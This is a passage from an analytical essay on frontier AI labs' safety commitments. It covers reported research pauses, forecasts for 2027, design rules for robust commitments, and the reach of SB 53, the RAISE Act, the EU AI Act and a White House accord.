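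If the sources are right, the two companies publicly argued against slowing research while their own was paused. They may have disagreed with the request but complied, or they may have wanted to protect other researchers from restrictions. The scope of the pause is also unclear. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, although independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic may have done that work before October, or the pause may not have applied to it.

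The technical lens explains the safeguards well, because the labs put controls on the specific abilities that worried them. It doesn't settle whether the labs should have paused. Further research could warn defenders sooner, but it could also produce discoveries for spies to steal. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal them. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

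Strategic calculation explains the reported pause better. If the government asks all three leading American labs to stop, none of them has to fear that the other two will get ahead. This reduces the competitive problem that Karnofsky gave as a reason not to pause alone, although the request doesn't bind foreign labs. But if Anthropic did stop a month before Google, it accepted some temporary disadvantage.

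The organizational lens is most useful for explaining the statement. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and Caputo and colleagues describe the statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. A text that had to suit two companies and several government offices would probably leave out a disputed or sensitive point such as the pause. This is an inference, since nobody has published the drafts.

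The personal lens adds little, because three companies with different leaders reportedly did the same thing. In February, Amodei refused the Defense Department's request to loosen a limit. The NSA later asked Anthropic to be more careful, and a company that sees itself as cautious could consistently refuse the first request and accept the second. Someone who attributed the February refusal to Amodei's resistance to government pressure would have expected Anthropic to refuse the NSA too.

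The reported pauses don't contradict Karnofsky's forecast. They covered one area of research, followed a government request and, as far as outsiders know, didn't stop the companies from training new models.

### Three predictions for June 30, 2027

The percentages in this table are judgments of how likely a "yes" would be if each lens were right.

| Question | Technical | Organizational | Personal | Naive forecast |
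|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic and OpenAI both announce that they have finished moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography? | 80% | 30% | No forecast | Yes |
| Will Anthropic's next policy revisions, taken together, weaken more existing commitments than they strengthen? | 30% | 70% | No forecast | No revision |
| Will Anthropic publicly oppose the NSA's proposed research rules while OpenAI accepts them? | 15% | 20% | 60% | No |

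The first question is whether the companies will finish the move in the first half of 2027, as they promised. They know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, which gives them a strong technical reason to be on time. But the work involves many systems and teams, so the organizational lens predicts that they will finish the critical systems and need longer for the rest. An announcement that covers only critical systems counts as "no".

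For the second question, the organizational lens predicts that Anthropic will continue to adjust its policy to what its teams can deliver. The technical lens predicts mostly stricter commitments, because recent evidence about hacking and cryptography points to greater danger. Zhu's definitions can determine which changes count. To make a prediction with the personal lens, we would need to know who is leading the revision. Karnofsky expects a version 4.0 at some point but hasn't said when.

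Anthropic will probably publish at least one revision in time. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows gaps between early versions that ranged from about six weeks to almost 13 months. By July 8, 2026, the company had made eight revisions in about 33.6 months, or one every 4.2 months on average. If revisions continue at that rate and occur independently, the chance of at least one in the 6.7 months from December 8 to the end of June is:

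1 − e^(−6.7 / 4.2) ≈ 0.80

If there is no revision, the second question doesn't count for or against any lens.

The third question concerns rules that the NSA was considering in early December. According to The Jerusalem Post, the rules could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, while Amodei has publicly refused a government demand, so the personal lens predicts that their companies will respond differently. Strategic calculation predicts that both will accept rules that also bind their competitors, and the organizational lens predicts that both will continue their existing cooperation with the agency. The question doesn't count if the NSA drops the proposals.

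If the companies miss the post-quantum deadline, an observer's odds for the organizational lens over the technical one should rise by a factor of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. If they meet it, the odds for the technical lens over the organizational one should rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7.

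## Designing commitments that hold

Each lens points to a different way a safety commitment can fail. Under the technical lens, it fails because nobody can measure the capability that triggers it, or because a lab can improve its score without reducing the danger. Under the organizational lens, it fails because the people responsible would lose too much by keeping it. Under the personal lens, it fails because it depends on a leader who later leaves or changes their mind. The design rules below are inferences from the cases at frontier labs. No lab has adopted all of them, so nobody knows how well they would work together.

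### Decide in advance what an unclear result means

A commitment that requires clear evidence of danger may never take effect, because tests become less informative as models improve. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

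The remedy is for a lab to add safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that a model is safe without them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This puts the burden of proof on the lab, which knows the model best and can pay for better tests.

The objection is that tests will eventually be unable to show that even harmless models are safe. If the next safeguards are too burdensome, the lab will be tempted to drop the rule, as Anthropic did. A commitment with two steps would be easier to keep. When the lab can no longer prove safety, it would add safeguards that it already has or can build within months. It would take a more drastic measure, such as a pause, only if there were positive evidence of danger. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't added any for automated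 AI research.

A two-step commitment leaves a gap, because tests of a dangerous model might give only unclear results. The first step should therefore require the lab to fund the study most likely to settle whether the model is dangerous, and to publish the result by a set date.

### Don't rely on one measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring progress in AI by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

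loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores on a measure that he argued labs should use to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A week later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would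 happen to a lab that ignored it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and that perplexity doesn't cover.

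Models could still become more capable under a limit on pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, their capabilities still improved about 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall. At that rate, if the best models gained 10 points a year without a limit, they would still gain about 5 with one. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading labs, which would also have more reason to improve the later stages of training if pretraining were capped.

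Perplexity scores from different labs are also hard to compare because they depend on how each lab divides text into tokens, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of 8^(100/80), or about 13.5. Labs could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text.

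Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as calling it a natural one for setting limits. Combining it with tests of the dangerous abilities themselves, and letting either one trigger the safeguards, makes sense because a lab would then have to game both. But this also produces more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, and they err independently, together they flag 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The first response to an alarm therefore has to be one the lab can keep carrying out even when many alarms are false.

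### Keep penalties bearable and targets achievable

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests that a very large penalty can influence the findings meant to trigger it. It may also produce less caution than a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has promised a twelve-month pause, but there is only a 5 percent chance that its staff would report the finding that triggers it and its leaders would then pause. The expected delay is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months. A two-month delay that the lab would carry out 60 percent of the time gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 months.

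Two months may be far too short to deal with a serious danger. The commitment could allow extensions, each requiring a new decision and published reasons. The lab would still lose a lot if the danger proved real, but nobody would have to accept the whole loss because of one ambiguous result.

Achievable targets work similarly, because staff have a reason to make sacrifices for a goal they can reach. By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had launched research projects on unusually strong security and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

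These two goals also show the weakness of the approach, because Anthropic could achieve them by starting projects and finishing a document, whether or not its models became safer. It also promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't achieve it. An outside body could approve the goals in advance and require some to describe results, such as how long it takes hired attackers to get past a safeguard.

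### Separate testers from those who bear the cost

Someone whose bonus, shares or launch date depends on a test result shouldn't have the last word on what it means. A lab can have its testers report to someone outside the product and research departments. The lab still has a stake in the result, though, so people outside the lab have to do some of the judging.

Anthropic has fairly strict rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone who works there. The reviewers' income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They may publish criticism of the report and of how the company treated them, as long as they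 protect confidential information. But Anthropic only has to commission such a review in limited circumstances.

Outside reviewers know less about a model than the people who built it, and giving them access creates a security risk. They may also become lenient if the lab chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and many of the securities that received top ratings later failed. Labs could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign reviewers. Williams and Freund accept that few suitable organizations exist, but suggest that a promise from Anthropic to work with them would encourage people to create more.

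Labs could improve their governance considerably by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues found that a framework combining the companies' best provisions would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. The gap was smaller in the other three areas they scored, perhaps because labs can borrow governance practices from older industries.

### Guarantee money and testing time

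OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment effort failed partly because nobody had settled how to measure 20 percent of the company's computing power. A clearer promise would state what the percentage refers to, how often the company must provide it, who can take it away and where outsiders can check the figures. For example, a lab could reserve at least 5 percent of the computing power it uses each quarter for safety research, carry over any unused part and have an auditor confirm the total.

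Such a guarantee keeps safety research from losing resources to urgent products every quarter. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure that the policy has sufficient resources, but doesn't specify an amount. Williams and Freund's proposal for minimum staffing would fill that gap.

A guaranteed budget can also be wasteful. Researchers may not have enough good ideas to use it, and managers may relabel ordinary product work as safety research. The guarantee should therefore be a low minimum with a strict definition of safety research, and the lab can spend more when it finds useful work.

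To protect testing time, the lab could promise testers a minimum number of working days with the final version of each major model. If training ended a week late, the launch would also move by a week. But requiring tests too often can make them worse. In its review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better methods. A minimum number of days for each major model avoids that problem, but the lab would need a definition of "major" that it can't reinterpret to avoid the commitment.

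### List every change

A lab can weaken a commitment by changing its text, without breaking it. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. Staff who want to loosen a rule would then have to expect questions about the change.

Existing law doesn't go this far. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must explain how and why they changed their frameworks. A company can satisfy both requirements with a general statement such as "we made our safeguards more flexible". By Zhu's strict measure, companies left 60 percent of material changes unannounced or only partly announced before the Californian law took effect in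 January 2026, and 67 percent afterwards. There is no sign that the law helped, though there were too few revisions to show that it made matters worse.

Anthropic's marked-up copies come closest to what Zhu wants. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the company's summaries did not identify two of the five material changes. But an important edit can be hard to spot in a marked-up copy with dozens of grammar corrections, and the copy doesn't show whether a change makes a rule stricter. A company would need to publish both the marked-up copy and a list of the material changes.

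It would also have to keep old versions available. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without giving it a new version label, and two of the replacements changed the substance. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate document on its legal duties, so outsiders can't check the company's list of changes to it.

### Make commitments survive a change of leader

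A commitment that one executive can cancel may last only until that person leaves or changes their mind. Requiring a second body to approve any cancellation makes the commitment less dependent on one person. That body needs its own information and powers it can realistically use. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in 2023, but using that power nearly destroyed the company. A power to postpone a release for 30 days or order another test would have been much easier to use.

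When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published the conditions for not opposing the change. Under these conditions, a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can demand more safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

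These powers are stronger than those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which has an advisory role. But when the reorganization took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The committee also depends on others to tell it about problems, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that management didn't keep them informed.

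Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its approval. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it planned for the Trust to eventually choose a majority of the board. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from an incompetent Trust, but it also gives the final say to people who could lose money from a pause.

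Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This legally protects directors who take a costly safety measure, but doesn't require them to take one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least $2 million in shares or 2 percent of all shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is about 0.00013 percent of the company, which means many investors qualify.

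Shared control can also restrain a leader who is more cautious than the board. If Amodei had needed several other bodies to approve his refusal of the Defense Department's terms, one of them might have asked for a compromise. The chief executive should therefore be able to tighten a safety rule alone but need others' consent to loosen one.

### Protect staff who report problems

Overseers outside a company's management often depend on employees to tell them what is happening. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report a possible breach. Staff can report anonymously to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company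 couldn't confirm.

Anthropic's departing employees may still sign agreements not to criticize the company, but these can't prevent them from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreements exist. OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 had no such protection. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is easier than accusing a colleague.

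These protections have limits. The channel is for breaches of the policy, so an employee can't use it to report that the policy itself is too weak. Anthropic can also change its promise, whereas staff can enforce a legal protection in court. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, but other staff who notice a problem may not qualify.

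More reporting can lead to more leaks and mistaken accusations. Companies can reduce both by giving staff a trusted outside body to report to, such as a regulator allowed to see confidential material. Without one, a worried employee's main alternatives are to keep quiet or talk to a journalist.

### What laws, reviews and the White House accord can compel

A lab can withdraw any of these promises unless someone outside the lab can enforce them. The existing instruments differ widely in what they can compel a lab to do.

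| Instrument | Main requirements | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents that could soon kill or injure people within 24 hours | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and implement a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
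| EU AI Act and code of practice | Maintain a framework, review it at least yearly and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Access to information, fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and withdrawal of a model from the EU market |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | An outside check on whether the company followed its procedures | Nothing |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Nothing by law |

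SB 53 makes a voluntary document partly binding, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The fines are small, since $1 million was less than 40 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its February 2026 rate. A published violation might hurt a company more by damaging its reputation.

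SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a measure that is becoming less useful. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The law may therefore not cover some of the most capable models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to apply from January 2027. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the act is similar to SB 53 but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they test for catastrophic risks. They add that generally only Congress can override such state laws.

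The EU has the strongest powers. Signing its code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. Signatories have to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when one of their own models will reach it. This forces a company to plan ahead, although the estimate could be wrong. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. At Anthropic's February revenue rate, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would have been about $420 million.

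None of these laws binds a competitor that stays out of the regulated market, which matters for Anthropic's argument that it can't pause alone. Zhang and colleagues propose that China also require its frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, which would weaken the argument that foreign rivals face no comparable rules. China already requires safety assessments before a public release, but these mainly concern content and ordinary security.

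Compliance reviews help find missed deadlines, incomplete tests and undocumented decisions. But the review Anthropic commissions each year covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report without checking whether its conclusions were correct. A company with a weak policy could easily pass this kind of review.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, and that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

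In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. A Reuters report on the same agreement gives January 31 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle those standards. Fixed dates make it easy to see whether a company has acted, but a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with any auditor it likes. The accord would be much stronger if it also guaranteed the auditors access to unreleased models and let them publish their findings.

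### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government can do far more than the accord suggests. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly didn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

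The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a model from the market quickly, which a fine imposed months later cannot do. But no published rule specified which capability would lead to a withdrawal or what Anthropic had to do to end one. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tested models. Companies can't prepare the right safeguards for a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of a danger, a political dispute or a rival's complaint.

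Officials have some reason for secrecy, since a precise explanation could show attackers a weakness. They also need room to respond to unforeseen dangers. They could keep this secrecy and flexibility and still publish the general criteria, give the company written reasons, and let a court with access to secret evidence review any order that lasts longer than, say, 14 days.

### Flexible or binding?

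Karnofsky argues for flexibility because nobody can say years in advance which tests and safeguards a future model will need. A detailed promise may then force staff to work on the wrong problem, and companies will promise less if they expect to be unable to correct their promises. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The company replaced a fixed list of tests because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and it stopped specifying exact controls for future models because it found this too rigid.

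The case for binding rules is that a lab usually wants flexibility most when a commitment becomes hard to keep, which is also when the public most needs the commitment. Zhu found that three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments loosened them, which suggests that labs mostly use flexibility to weaken their commitments. A promise that a lab can cancel at any time also gives its competitors little reason to slow down. If a law bound all the labs, Karnofsky's main objection to pausing alone would be much weaker.

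Each argument is strongest for a different part of a commitment. Labs should be able to revise the tests, scores and technical safeguards, because they know too little to set them for years ahead. The commitment should be binding on who decides, what happens when a result is unclear, how much time and money testers get, and how the text may change, because labs already know enough to settle these. A pause long enough for a lab to lose its position probably needs a law or an agreement that also covers its rivals, because there is little reason to expect a lab to keep such a promise alone.

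A binding rule on how labs change their safety commitments would address a problem in several of the cases. A lab could tighten a commitment immediately, but could loosen one only after 90 days, with published reasons and the consent of an independent body. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to delay the model, meet the old standard or start the discussion three months earlier. Because a lab might otherwise be stuck for 90 days with a commitment that turned out to be harmful, the independent body could shorten the wait in an emergency if it published its decision.

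### A weak commitment, rewritten

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep up with competitors' safeguards. Williams and Freund welcome the promise because it could lead to a "race to the top". But the promise leaves every important judgment to the company. The rewritten version below applies the design rules, and its numbers are only illustrations.

| Anthropic's wording | Weakness | Rewritten clause |
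|---|---|---|
| "strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a risk mitigation" | Nobody has to look for evidence | Every quarter, a team outside the product and research departments compares our safeguards with those our competitors have described publicly. Staff and outside reviewers may suggest others. |
| "a significant improvement" | No test and no rule for unclear results | A safeguard qualifies if independent testers find that it at least halves the success rate of attacks, or if they can't rule this out within 30 days. |
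| "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | The company estimates the cost itself | We adopt a qualifying safeguard unless an outside auditor confirms that it would use more than 1 percent of our computing power. We reserve that amount in each year's budget. |
| "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" | Trying is enough, and there is no deadline | Within 90 days, we introduce the safeguard or another that the same testers find at least as effective. |
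| "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" | Missing the standard has no consequence | If we miss the deadline, we release no more capable model until we meet it, for up to 60 days. The board can end the delay earlier only with the Trust's consent and published reasons. |
| No clause on changes to this promise | The board can weaken it just before a launch | We list every change and say whether it loosens the promise. A looser version takes effect after 90 days and needs the Trust's consent. |

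Suppose 6 percent of attacks get past Anthropic's filter, and testers estimate the rate for a competitor's filter at between 1 and 4 percent. The standard is half of Anthropic's rate, or 3 percent, so the testers can't tell whether the competitor's filter meets it. The original wording would let Anthropic decide that the evidence wasn't strong enough. The rewritten wording would require it to adopt the filter or something equally good, provided the cost stayed below the limit.

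Competitors that keep their safeguards secret would rarely trigger the new version, and one that wanted to slow Anthropic down could advertise a safeguard that was awkward to copy. The limits on cost and delay reduce that risk, but they also let Anthropic reject an expensive safeguard that would prevent a disaster. Karnofsky could fairly object that the figures are guesses. The last clause lets the company correct them, as long as it does so publicly and well before the next launch.
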